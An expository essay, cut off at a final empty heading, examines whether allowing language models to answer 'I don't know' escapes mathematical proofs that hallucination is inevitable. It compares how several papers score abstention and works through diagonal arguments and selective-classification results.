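# Does saying "I don't know" escape the proofs that language models must hallucinate?

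## What do the impossibility results claim, and what would count as escaping them?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer to a question. Some of its answers are fluent, specific and false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles. Researchers call such false definite answers hallucinations. A model can instead give an abstention, which is an explicit reply, such as "I don't know", that gives no answer.

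Researchers appear to disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated, which is partly a mathematical question. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove that for every language model, there is some possible set of facts under which it gets something wrong. They conclude that no choice of architecture, training data or prompt can eliminate hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web summary of the Kalai paper of the same title, lists the inevitability of hallucination among common misconceptions. It says hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain."

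The paper is a little more guarded. Kalai and colleagues cite Xu's theorem as a view they reject, and hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models (models that have been pretrained on a large body of text but not trained further), and even then only under a condition on how closely the model's outputs match the statistics of its training text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version that *Nature* published in April 2026, describes hallucination as a product of training objectives and evaluation incentives rather than an inherent deficiency. Yet in November 2026 Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* quoted Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the paper, as saying "Hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset." OpenAI lists Vempala as a contributor to the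 announcement that calls inevitability a misconception. Vempala has probably not changed position, because "inevitable" is short for "inevitable under certain conditions", and the conditions differ from one statement to the next.

### Models, worlds and the diagonal argument

Xu and colleagues describe a model only by its inputs and outputs, as a function *h* that takes a string *s* and returns a string *h*(*s*). A ground-truth function *f* assigns each input its one correct output, such as "Fish" for the question of whether a shark is a fish or a mammal. The full list of inputs with their correct outputs makes up one possible world, and a model errs in that world wherever its output differs from the correct one. (Proofs differ in how they decide whether "I don't know" counts as an error.) The main requirement is that *h* be a total computable function, meaning that some program computes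 it and halts on every input. Ordinary chatbots meet this requirement.

The proof is a diagonal argument, a technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Three models and three yes-or-no questions are enough to illustrate it.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **yes** | yes |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
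| Truth | no | no | yes |

We fill in the bottom row by going down the diagonal and reversing each entry. Model A answers yes to question 1 and model B answers yes to question 2, so the truth for both questions is no. Model C answers no to question 3, so the truth there is yes. Each model is now wrong at least once, however it works internally.

In this table, a majority vote of the three models would get every question right. But the vote is itself a model. If we add it as a fourth row, add a fourth question, and set the truth there to the opposite of whatever the vote returns, the vote gets that question wrong. Xu and colleagues likewise point out that an ensemble, which combines several models, is itself a model, so the theorem covers it.

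The infinite version works the same way for any collection of models that a program can list one after another. One such collection contains every model whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and Xu and colleagues place all existing language models in it. They give each stage of each model's training its own row, so that more training does not help, and they set the truth for question *i* to something other than the output in row *i*. A program can compute this truth by running the model in row *i* on question *i* and changing the output, because the model always halts. If answers are open-ended rather than yes or no, the truth for question *i* can be set to differ from the outputs of every row up to and including *i*, which makes every model on the list wrong infinitely often. Applying the construction to a single model's training stages gives the most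 general result, that for every computable model there is a computable world in which each stage of that model is wrong on at least one question.

For every model, the proof constructs a world in which that model hallucinates, but nothing in the theorem identifies that world with ours. Xu and colleagues argue that because their formal world is part of the real one, hallucination cannot be eliminated in real models either. The theorem alone does not justify that step. Elsewhere they state the practical conclusion more carefully, saying that language models that learn only from input-output pairs will hallucinate when people use them as general problem solvers.

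Kalai and colleagues answer with a counterexample, a model built from a question-answer database and a calculator. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and well-formed sums, such as 3+8, and replies "I don't know" to anything else. Such a model would never hallucinate. It does not contradict the theorem, because it has to be right in only one world, the actual one, and its builders knew the relevant facts about that world when they filled the database. So both papers can be correct, and much of the disagreement is about which of the two statements should be described as showing that hallucination is "inevitable".

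Some replies to Xu and colleagues do not depend on abstention. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) accepts that errors remain across an infinite set of inputs, but shows that good enough data and a suitable algorithm can make their probability arbitrarily small. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Bowen Xu, 2025) objects that real models only handle strings of limited length. There are finitely many of those, so in theory a large enough training set could contain them all, although the number is far too large for this to be practical.

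### Right, wrong or abstained

A system that must answer every question yes or no will get some wrong if the questions are rich enough. This result is not in dispute. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, treats it as standard and traces it to the work of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s. For example, no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually halt, so any program that always answers this question yes or no is sometimes wrong. The disagreement is about systems that may decline to answer.

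The model can then answer each question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain. Suppose four models take the same ten-question test.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Q | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| R | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 10 |

P and Q have the same accuracy, 40%, so a leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank them equal. But P gave six false answers and Q gave one. The difference comes from their coverage, the share of questions that get a definite answer, which is 100% for P and 50% for Q. R has a coverage of 20% and made no mistakes.

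A model is sound if it is never wrong when it answers, and abstentions do not count against it. Imamura defines soundness over a whole family of questions, each asking whether some number *x* belongs to a set *A*, so a perfect score on ten questions does not establish it. The system can output Yes, No or Abstain. It is sound if *x* is in *A* whenever it outputs Yes and outside *A* whenever it outputs No. It covers a set of questions *D* if it outputs Yes or No on every question in *D*. A system that is sound and covers *D* therefore correctly answers Yes or No to every question in *D*. Abstain has to be an actual output, so a program that runs forever without producing anything has not abstained.

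OpenAI gives a real case that resembles P and Q. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 24% of questions right compared to 22%. But o4-mini gave false answers to 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gave false answers to 26% and abstained on 52%. Neither model is close to sound, since even gpt-5-thinking-mini got about 54% of the questions it answered wrong.

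A model can also give fewer false answers without becoming more reliable. Suppose model P from the table withholds each answer on a coin toss. On average it now gives two right answers and three wrong ones, so its hallucination rate falls from 60% of questions to 30%, but 60% of the answers it gives are still wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that abstentions count as wrong answers in accuracy scores and as right answers in the hallucination rate. To see whether a model abstains on the right questions, one needs both its coverage and the error rate among the answers it gives.

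### What "escape" could mean

The claim that abstention escapes the impossibility proofs has at least three readings, and they differ enormously in how hard they are to satisfy.

**The theorem's wording no longer applies.** This kind of escape is easy. Xu and colleagues say that their general theorem does not apply to a model that draws on a search engine or a database, because such a model gets information about the ground truth from outside its training examples. They infer only that this help might reduce false answers, not that it would eliminate them. Similarly, if a proof assumes that the model always gives a definite answer, it does not cover a model that can say "I don't know", but that model may still be wrong all the time.

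**Some model never asserts a falsehood.** This is true because a model that replies "I don't know" to everything never asserts anything, so it is sound in every possible world. Xu and colleagues grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates, Kalai and colleagues call such a model degenerate, and Imamura calls the observation trivial. If OpenAI's sentence about abstention meant only this, it would be true but would not help anyone who wanted an answer.

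The main question is whether a useful model can avoid ever asserting a falsehood. We can't settle it without first specifying how much a model must answer to count as useful.

Learning theorists faced the same difficulty with much simpler systems. As *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) recounts, Rivest and Sloan introduced a form of learning in which the learner may say "I don't know" but may never be wrong. A learner that always abstains would meet that condition, so the definition also requires that, with high probability, the learner abstain on no more than a small fraction of cases. Usefulness in this sense is coverage weighted by how often each case comes up. Imamura instead asks which particular sets of questions a sound system can be guaranteed to answer. A model could meet the first standard without meeting the second, for example by answering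 99% of the questions people send it but abstaining on every hard one.

Xu and colleagues require much less of a useful model. It only has to eventually answer some question from outside its training data, however many it declines first. They claim that even a model that meets only this requirement will still hallucinate in some world.

The database with a calculator attached meets a low standard, because it can answer endlessly many sums that nobody stored in advance. A sound model therefore need not be limited to repeating its records. The database fails a higher standard because, outside arithmetic, it can only look up stored answers. Bowen Xu thinks that "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong answer, but he also rejects a machine that answers only what it has memorised. A system that has been told that 1+1=2 and that x\*2=x+x ought to be able to work out 1\*2. A calculator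 can do that, but it is harder to answer questions that require a model to infer from patterns in past experience, because nothing guarantees that those patterns will hold.

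## How do the proofs score "I don't know"?

If someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday and it replies "I don't know", some of the impossibility proofs count that reply as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues count it as valid, and Imamura treats it as a separate kind of output, neither right nor wrong. One clause in the definitions usually determines how a proof scores the reply, and much of what the proof can show about abstention depends on that clause.

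### Proofs in which any mismatch is an error

Xu and colleagues define the ground truth *f*(*s*) as "the only correct output" for an input *s*. A model *h* hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, *h*(*s*) differs from *f*(*s*) for some input *s*. This definition compares strings, so if the correct output for their shark question is "Fish.", then "Mammal.", "It's a fish" and "I don't know" are all hallucinations.

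"I don't know" is correct only if *f*(*s*) is that exact string. This doesn't help much, because the definition allows only one correct output for each input. If "I don't know" were the correct output for a birthday question, a model that gave the actual date would be hallucinating.

Taken literally, the theorem covers a model that replies "I don't know" to everything. Such a model is a total computable function, so the diagonal argument applies to it. To construct the correct answers, Xu and colleagues need a rule that turns any string into a different one, and they suggest taking the next string in a list of all strings. If the list is ordered by length and then alphabetically, the string after "I don't know" is "I don't knox". The model therefore hallucinates in a world where the correct answer to every question is "I don't knox". The proof is valid, but nobody would say that this model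 asserted a falsehood. In their introduction, Xu and colleagues describe hallucination more narrowly, as plausible information that is factually incorrect or nonsensical.

The difference matters most for hard problems. Xu and colleagues list several on which they say certain kinds of model must hallucinate. One is satisfiability, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. For example, "(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or *z*) and (not *y*)" is satisfiable, because it is true when *x* and *z* are true and *y* is false. Three variables can be set in only eight ways, but 300 can be set in more than 10^90. Xu and colleagues assume that P ≠ NP, which implies that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the formula's length. If so, any model that always finishes within such a limit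 will fail to output the correct yes or no for some formula.

But it can fail by saying "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. Imagine a program that tries up to a million assignments. It replies "yes" if it finds one that works, "no" if it has tried them all without success, and "I don't know" if it reaches a million with some still untried. This program is fast and never wrong, whether or not P equals NP. By Xu and colleagues' definition, it hallucinates every time it says "I don't know".

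Another problem on their list is to write out every string of length *n* that uses only two characters. There are eight such strings when *n* is 3 and more than a quadrillion when *n* is 50. A model that said there were too many strings to write out would be telling the truth, but its reply would still be a hallucination under the formal definition.

Xu and colleagues do not seem to want this consequence. In a side note to their discussion of practical implications, they say that the result concerns only "useful" models, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. The second remark contradicts their formal definition, under which a model that always says "I don't know" does hallucinate, in the "knox" world among others. The side note must rely on a different definition, not stated there, in which refusing is not an error. They also say that once a model answers an unseen question,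 the diagonal technique can be applied to that answer. This claim needs its own proof, because they proved their theorems under the stricter definition.

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, reach much the same definition by a different method. They compare a model's output with that of an imagined ideal model and count the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. Any number above zero is a hallucination, so if the ideal model outputs "Fish.", leaving off the full stop is a hallucination. They allow a model to output any string and never discuss refusal. "I don't know" is therefore a hallucination unless the ideal model would give exactly the same reply, and they do not say when it would.

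Another argument by Banerjee and colleagues treats an admission of ignorance as a hallucination. They suppose that a model produces a sentence saying that there are facts beyond those in its training data. If the sentence is false, it is a hallucination. If it is true, nothing in the training data can verify it, and they count unverifiable output as hallucination too. Under their definition, then, a model hallucinates even when it correctly says its knowledge is incomplete. The argument applies only to a model that produces this sentence, and it doesn't show that a model must do so.

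They end with a prompt that no model could satisfy. It asks for a five-word sentence preceded by a countdown of the remaining words, with the countdown extended backwards as far as possible. The countdown can always be extended, so the expected response has no beginning, and they conclude that a model must hallucinate. A sensible model might say that the task is impossible. That reply would differ from the expected response, but so would any finite reply, so even an ideal model would fail.

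Wang, Shi and colleagues explicitly count refusal as a failure in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, a 2026 conference paper. One of their examples is a prompt that asks a model for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate. Any sentence the model produces is therefore wrong, and they add that "silence or refusal is a failure to complete the task". Their diagonal proof makes every string correct except the model's most likely one, so, oddly, a model whose most likely reply is "I don't know" would have been right if it had said anything else.

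They also say that a model faced with the halting problem must "guess or refuse", and that this leads to hallucination. They measure hallucination by comparing the model's probabilities with the true ones. When there is one correct answer and the model gives it probability *p*, the measure reduces to −ln *p*, and lower is better. A model that tosses a coin between "Halts" and "Doesn't Halt" gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and scores about 0.69. A model that always says "I don't know" gives the correct answer a probability of zero, so its score is infinite, the same as for a model that is certain of the wrong answer. A model that has no idea whether a program halts therefore scores better by guessing than by saying "I don't know".

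### Proofs that leave room for abstention

Suzuki and colleagues loosen these definitions by giving each input a set of acceptable outputs, so a model hallucinates only if its output is outside the set. "Fish." and "It's a fish" can then both be correct. They do not say whether "I don't know" should generally be in the set. They do discuss the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms can neither prove nor disprove. When the question is whether the hypothesis is true, they accept a reply that explains this, but that reply is an informed answer rather than an abstention.

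Suzuki and colleagues prove their own version of the impossibility theorem, in which a single choice of the sets of acceptable answers makes every model hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. The theorem holds only because these sets can leave out "I don't know". If every set had to include it, a model that always gave that reply would never hallucinate.

The same scoring makes their positive result stronger than it first appears. To show that hallucinations can become arbitrarily rare, they use an algorithm that memorises its training examples and returns an empty string for everything else. They count the empty string as a hallucination unless it is an acceptable reply. They therefore show that any failure to give an acceptable reply, including silence, can become arbitrarily rare.

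*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) studies a model that produces documents without a prompt, so it is never asked a question. Each document contains at most one "factoid", an arbitrary claim such as that a particular woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A factoid is either a fact or a hallucination. The paper assigns an "empty fact" to any document that makes no such claim, and by definition the empty fact always counts as a fact. The paper does not treat "I don't know" as a possible answer, but a document that says only this would presumably be assigned the empty fact too.

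Calibration pushes Kalai and Vempala's model to make claims. Roughly, the probability the model gives to a piece of information has to match how often that information appears in the kind of text it was trained on. A model that never made a claim would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated if its training text was full of statements about what people had for lunch. In a footnote, they mention a model that starts a sentence and then backs out by saying it has no idea, which they note is unlikely if the training text contains no such retractions. Despite the paper's title, they say their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

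In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues add prompts and an explicit "I don't know". They divide plausible responses into valid ones and errors. For example, they count "I don't know Zdan's birthday" as valid and a misspelled greeting as an error. Errors therefore include more than hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods.

Their model of arbitrary facts gives each prompt exactly two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". If there are 365 possible birthdays, the other 364 dates are errors. "I don't know" is valid however easy the question is, so a model that declined to give Einstein's birthday would not be making an error. It is also valid when a problem is too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message with no feasible way of doing so, though under Xu and colleagues' definition that response would be a hallucination.

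One theorem in the same paper does force an answer, because it covers multiple-choice questions with exactly one valid response each. The example is a trigram model, an old type of language model that chooses each word based only on the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of..." and the same sentence beginning with "He", choosing "her mind" or "his mind" each time. Both prompts end in "out of", so the model cannot tell them apart and gets at least half of its completions wrong on average. If "I don't know" were also valid, the model could give that response both times and make no errors.

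In the abstract of the *Nature* version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods", and "I don't know" is clearly not one.

Imamura doesn't have to decide whether "I don't know" is correct, because Abstain is a separate output that never counts as a hallucination. Removing Abstain gives the old result about systems that must always answer yes or no. With Abstain, the system doesn't have to answer any question until someone specifies which ones it must cover.

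| Paper | Permitted outputs | Status of "I don't know" | What forces an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Any string | A hallucination unless it is the one correct output, although a side note exempts models that never answer | The model must match the one correct output; in the side note, it must eventually answer an unseen question |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Any string | Not discussed; a hallucination unless the ideal model gives the same reply | The model must match the ideal model exactly |
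| Wang and colleagues | A probability for each string | A failure, which they count as hallucination | The model must give the correct output a high probability |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Any string | A hallucination unless it is in the acceptable set | The acceptable set may leave it out |
| Kalai and Vempala | Documents, with no prompt | Not discussed; text that makes no claim is never a hallucination | Calibration to training text that makes claims |
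| Kalai and colleagues (2025) | Any plausible response to a prompt | Valid for arbitrary facts; unavailable in pure multiple choice | Calibration, or a lack of other options in multiple choice |
| Imamura | Yes, No or Abstain | Never a hallucination | The system must cover a specified set of questions |

A model that declines every question would satisfy any definition that never penalises abstention, so each of these papers needs a further requirement, listed in the last column, to prove impossibility. Xu and colleagues build this requirement into the definition of an error. Imamura and both Kalai papers mostly keep it separate, which makes it easier to see what happens when the requirement changes.

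### Failure and falsehood

Bowen Xu objects to the assumption that each input has a single correct answer, and as part of that objection he holds that "I don't know" should not simply count as wrong. He points out that many sentences can express the same meaning. He also considers problems that have no solution, are too hard to compute or need too many resources. Humans cannot solve those either, and a model can avoid hallucinating by saying something like "I am not able to solve that".

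I think it helps to separate the two parts of this objection.

Suzuki and colleagues allow for paraphrase and still prove their version of the theorem. But "I don't know" is not a paraphrase of "Fish," so someone has to decide whether it is an acceptable response. The theorem holds only if it is unacceptable for at least some questions.

The best defence of the strict definition is that it fits the question Xu and colleagues ask, which is whether any training procedure could produce a model that gives the correct output for every input, whatever the facts turn out to be. Such a model would be a general problem solver. If someone asks it whether a formula is satisfiable and it replies "I don't know", it has not misled them, but it has not solved the problem either. If that reply counted as success, a model could succeed by declining every problem. Declining can also be harmful, since a model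 that controls a robot could cause an accident by doing nothing.

Bowen Xu accepts part of this, since he rejects a machine that answers only what it has memorised. He argues that one type of hallucination, false generalisation to cases outside the training data, is inevitable. But if "I don't know" is not a wrong answer, a machine that gives it has failed to generalise rather than generalised falsely. His claim of inevitability therefore also depends on requiring the machine to answer.

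This defence justifies the definition but not calling everything it covers "hallucination". Xu and colleagues prove that no computable model can be right about everything in every possible world. A model can fall short of that by giving a false answer or by giving none, so a proof that it must fail does not show that it must say something false. If a model had to fail on 20% of questions, it might give false answers to all of those, or it might decline them all and never say anything false.

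The two ways of counting can give very different results for real models. In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, counting only false answers gives hallucination rates of 75% for o4-mini and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. If "I don't know" also counted as a hallucination, the rates would be 76% and 78%, so gpt-5-thinking-mini would look slightly worse.

People who label hallucinations sometimes make this distinction. The labelling instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) classify vague or non-committal answers as incorrect but not as hallucinations, unless they contradict the reference answer or include a specific false detail.

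Most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They point out that under this kind of grading a model never does best by abstaining, because a guess has some chance of being right. Xu and colleagues' strict definition of hallucination has the same effect, so a developer who trained a model to hallucinate as rarely as possible in their sense would be training it to guess.

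## Can a model that may decline to answer avoid every false answer?

It can, but how much it can still answer depends on what its builders know about the world. If they know nothing beyond the training data, the model can safely answer only the questions in that data. If they can rule out enough possible worlds in advance, it may be able to answer almost every question. Both results come from repeating the diagonal argument without counting "I don't know" as a false answer.

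### The diagonal argument with abstention

Xu and colleagues match each trained model with one question, then choose a correct answer that differs from the model's output. If the model abstains on that question, no choice of correct answer makes it wrong, so we have to look for one that it does answer. The three models below sometimes abstain.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
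| Model A | abstain | **yes** | abstain |
| Model B | **yes** | no | abstain |
| Model C | abstain | no | abstain |
| Truth | no | no | either |

Model A abstains on question 1, so we move on to question 2, where it answers yes, and set the truth to no. Model B answers yes to question 1, which is still open, so we set the truth there to no as well. Model C answers only question 2, and its answer is correct in the world we have built. We can't change the truth for question 2 without making model A right. In fact no world makes all three models wrong, because A and C each answer only question 2 and give opposite answers. (If the answers were open-ended, the truth for question 2 could differ from both.)

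With infinitely many questions, it is easier to find one whose correct answer we have not yet chosen. By the time we reach the hundredth model, we have used at most 99 questions. If that model answers at least 100, at least one of those questions is still unused, and we can choose a correct answer for it that differs from the model's. The argument therefore works for any list of models that each answer infinitely many questions, even if they decline a million for each one they answer.

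What a model learns in training depends on the true answers, which we are still choosing. Xu and colleagues avoid this circularity by how they number the rows of their table. They always put a stage of training that includes the answers to the first ten questions in row 11 or later, so it is matched with a question that has not yet been used in training.

If a model may abstain, the theorem about a single model still holds as long as the model, at every stage of training, answers at least one question whose correct answer we have not yet fixed. We start with the untrained model, find a question that it answers, and set the correct answer to something else. Then we fix the correct answer to the first training question, if it is still open, and train the model on it. We look for an open question that the newly trained model answers, and again set its correct answer to something else. Each search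 ends, so a program can carry out the whole construction, and the resulting ground truth is computable, as in the original proof. But if at some stage the model answers only questions whose correct answers we have already fixed, the construction fails there.

Xu and colleagues' definition of hallucination also needs repair. Under it, a model hallucinates only if it makes an error at every stage of training. If abstentions aren't errors, a model that says "I don't know" to everything before training begins would never count as hallucinating, even if it gave false answers at every later stage. It makes more sense to judge each trained stage separately.

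### The theorem that survives

Suppose a model has finished training on a list of questions with their correct answers. Every question has at least two possible answers, and any ground-truth function that agrees with the list might be the true one. If the model never gives a false answer, whichever of these functions is true, then it answers only questions on the list.

To prove this, suppose the model gives the answer *a* to a question *q* that is not in its data. Take any ground-truth function *f* that agrees with the data. If *f*(*q*) is not *a*, the model's answer is false under *f*. If *f*(*q*) is *a*, change *f* only at *q*, to some other answer. The new function still agrees with the data, because *q* is not in the data, so training would have gone exactly the same way. The model would still answer *a*, which is false under the new function. So the model's answer is false under at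 least one ground-truth function that agrees with the data.

This supplies the proof missing from Xu and colleagues' side note about "useful" models. The converse of the theorem is also true: a model that looks up its training data and abstains on everything else is sound in all of these worlds.

The proof does not depend on the model being a program, so it applies equally to a person. It is a version of the problem of induction, the problem that past experience cannot guarantee anything about new cases. Bowen Xu illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's turkey. A farmer feeds the turkey at the same time every day, and it concludes that he always will, but one day he slaughters it. If the turkey had always said "I don't know" about the next day, it would never have been wrong, but it would never have predicted a meal either.

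An answer to a question the data don't settle is false in many of the worlds that fit the data. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions and the data contain the answers to seven. Eight worlds are still possible, and any answer to one of the other three questions is false in four of them. A model that answers all three is completely right in only one of the eight. A birthday given for someone who isn't in the data is false in 364 of every 365 worlds (ignoring leap years). The theorem does not assume that these worlds are equally likely, though, and in practice some will be much more plausible than others.

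Bowen Xu considers training a second model to detect and filter out false answers, but objects that the detector would also have to generalise to new cases. The theorem confirms this objection, because a model with a detector attached is still a model that sometimes abstains. If it answers even one unseen question, that answer is false in some world. A search engine does help, because once the model has looked up the answer to a question, that question counts as part of its data, and the model can answer it safely if the source is right.

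### Every model errs somewhere, but every world has a model that doesn't

The surviving theorem is that every model that answers an unseen question errs in some possible world. But in each possible world, some model answers many questions and never errs. These two statements are compatible, as we can see with a single unseen question.

| Model's reply | World where the answer is yes | World where the answer is no |
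|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | right | wrong |
| "No" | wrong | right |
| "I don't know" | abstains | abstains |

Of the two models that answer, one is right only in the first world and the other is right only in the second. Someone who can't risk a false answer therefore has to choose "I don't know", unless they know which world they are in and can choose the model that is right there.

The worlds that Xu and colleagues construct show this clearly. They make the ground truth computable, which means that some program computes it. That program always halts, so it meets their definition of a language model, and it answers every question correctly. It may be too slow to appear on the list of models that the proof defeats, but it exists. (If no program computes the truth, there are further limits even when only one world is possible, which Imamura studies.)

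The mere existence of a perfect model proves little. Some program gives the correct birthday of everyone who ever lived, including people whose birthdays nobody recorded, but no one could pick it out from all the programs that give wrong ones. To show that hallucinations are not inevitable, OpenAI therefore needs a model that someone could build.

The database with a calculator that Kalai and colleagues describe in the 2025 OpenAI paper meets this requirement. The database is safe under the theorem because it answers only questions whose answers it already has. The calculator is also consistent with the theorem, although it answers sums that nobody stored. It would be wrong if the ground-truth function, in Xu and colleagues' sense, agreed with every stored answer but made 3+8 equal 12. The builders can rule out that function in advance because they know what addition is and did not have to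 infer it from examples.

A database with a calculator is a language model by Xu and colleagues' definition, because it is a total computable function from strings to strings. It also fits the definition in the OpenAI paper, where a language model is a probability distribution over responses, because it gives one response a probability of 100%. But the paper calls "density estimation", which means matching the statistics of the training text, the basic goal of statistical language modelling, and says that some models avoid errors only by failing at it. Its examples are a model that always says "I don't know" and one that repeats random training documents. The database with a calculator would also fail at density estimation.

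I think the example refutes the claim that anything meeting the formal definition must hallucinate in the actual world, but it doesn't show that a system resembling ChatGPT could avoid hallucinating. A database may still be the better tool for some purposes. Kalai and colleagues point out in the *Nature* version that language models often invent references to books and articles, and that a database of titles filled from the same training data would be more reliable.

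### Ruling out worlds in advance

The calculator can answer new questions safely because its builders already know the rule. A learner that knows only what kind of rule to look for can sometimes do nearly as well.

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, studied learners that are never wrong. The learner sees examples that a teacher has marked positive or negative, then produces a program that answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" to new cases. They call the learner reliable if every "Yes" and "No" is correct, and useful if, with high probability, the program abstains in at most a small fraction of cases. The user chooses that fraction. The new cases must come from the same source as the examples, and the learner must finish in a reasonable time.

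The usual standard in learning theory at the time allowed the program to be wrong in that small fraction of cases. Rivest and Sloan require it to abstain in those cases instead, so it has to recognise them.

Their learner does this by keeping every rule that fits the examples, instead of choosing one. If all the remaining rules give the same reply to a new case, the learner gives that reply. Otherwise it says "I don't know". The true rule fits the examples, so it is always among those that remain, and any reply they all give is therefore correct.

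One example is a simplified version of the US tax rules on who counts as a dependant. The full rule combines conditions on income, age, family relationship and other factors, with far too many possible combinations to track. The teacher therefore breaks it into small pieces, such as "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college", and teaches one per lesson. If the learner has never seen a case like an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, it can say "I don't know" rather than misclassify her. Because it keeps a separate list of possible rules for each piece, it can also identify which piece is causing the doubt and ask for more examples of it.

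*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) proves that no strategy that is certain never to err can answer a larger share of cases than one that answers exactly where all the rules that fit the data agree. If a strategy answers a case on which two of those rules disagree, its answer contradicts at least one of them, and that rule might be the true one. The version of Xu and colleagues' theorem that still holds here is the special case in which every function is a possible rule. The functions that fit the data then agree only on the cases in the data.

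Agreement can extend much further when the rules have some structure. Suppose an exam has a secret pass mark and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A learner sees the scores of 99 students and whether each passed. If the highest failing score is 61.2 and the lowest passing score is 63.1, the pass mark must be between them. The learner can safely say that anyone who scored 61.2 or less failed and anyone who scored 63.1 or more passed. It abstains only on scores in between.

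The sound learner abstains on about 2% of new students on average. If one new student joins the 99, the learner has to abstain only if that student has the highest failing score or the lowest passing score of all 100. Each of the 100 students is equally likely to be in either position, so the chance is 2 in 100. With 199 examples it would be 2 in 200. A learner that always answered, and assumed that the pass mark was halfway between 61.2 and 63.1, would give the same answers on the other 98% of students. It would usually guess right on the remaining 2%, and would be wrong about roughly 0.5% of all new students on average. So the sound learner gives up roughly three correct answers for each false one it avoids.

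A failing exam score of 61 settles the result for every lower score, but one person's birthday gives no information about anyone else's. Kalai and colleagues model such arbitrary facts by choosing the correct answer to each question at random and independently of the others. For anyone who isn't in the data, all 365 dates remain possible, so a sound model can only give birthdays it has seen. Its coverage could still be high if most people ask about celebrities in the data, such as Einstein. But extra data would help only by adding more people, whereas the exam learner can judge scores that nobody in its data received.

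### What it costs never to be wrong

Suppose there are *N* possible rules and the learner sees *m* random examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − *p*, the coverage of the sound learner is at least

1 − (0.69 × *N* + ln(1/*p*)) / *m*,

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. (If there are fewer possible questions than rules, *N* can stand for the number of questions instead.) With 100 rules, 1,000 examples and *p* set to 5%, the learner is guaranteed to answer at least 92.8% of questions, all of them correctly.

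The usual guarantee for a learner that always answers is similar but has ln *N* in place of 0.69 × *N*. With the same 100 rules and 1,000 examples, that learner is wrong on at most about 0.8% of questions. With a million rules, its limit would rise only to about 1.7%, while the sound learner would have no guarantee of answering anything. The learner that always answers needs only one rule that is nearly right, while the sound learner can answer only when all the remaining rules agree. Even if each of those rules is nearly right, they may go wrong on different questions.

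El-Yaniv and Wiener show that, in general, the guarantee for the sound learner can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Their worst case is like looking for the one faulty bulb in a box. Each working bulb the learner tests rules out only one possibility. Until it finds the faulty bulb or has only one left to test, it has to say "I don't know" about the untested bulbs, even though guessing "working" would nearly always be right.

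The formula gives no guarantee when there are infinitely many possible rules and infinitely many possible questions. The exam learner still does well, although the pass mark could be any number between 0 and 100. But El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which a sound learner can answer nothing new. Each case is a point in a plane, and the true rule is a straight line with positive cases on one side and negative cases on the other. All the points lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the line passes between them. Any new point on an arc sticks out slightly from the points around it, so one line that fits the data classifies it as positive and another classifies it as negative. The learner therefore has to abstain. This happens with probability 1 for every new point, however many examples the learner has seen.

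A learner that always answered would make few errors on the same problem. El-Yaniv and Wiener quote a standard theorem which implies that, with 95% confidence, any line that fits 10,000 examples will be wrong on less than 0.7% of new points. To be certain of avoiding those errors, the learner would have to decline to answer on every new point. This is a strong argument for tolerating a small error rate.

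The arcs are an unusually bad case. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that when the points come from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, the share of abstentions shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. The learner can also decide when to abstain without listing all the lines. It adds the new point to its data as a positive case and checks whether some line still fits, then does the same with the point as a negative case. If some line fits in each case, it abstains.

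Abstentions of this kind can also guide further learning, because they identify the questions whose answers would eliminate some of the remaining rules. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012) use this connection in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* to derive results about learners that choose which examples to ask about.

### When the true rule is not on the list

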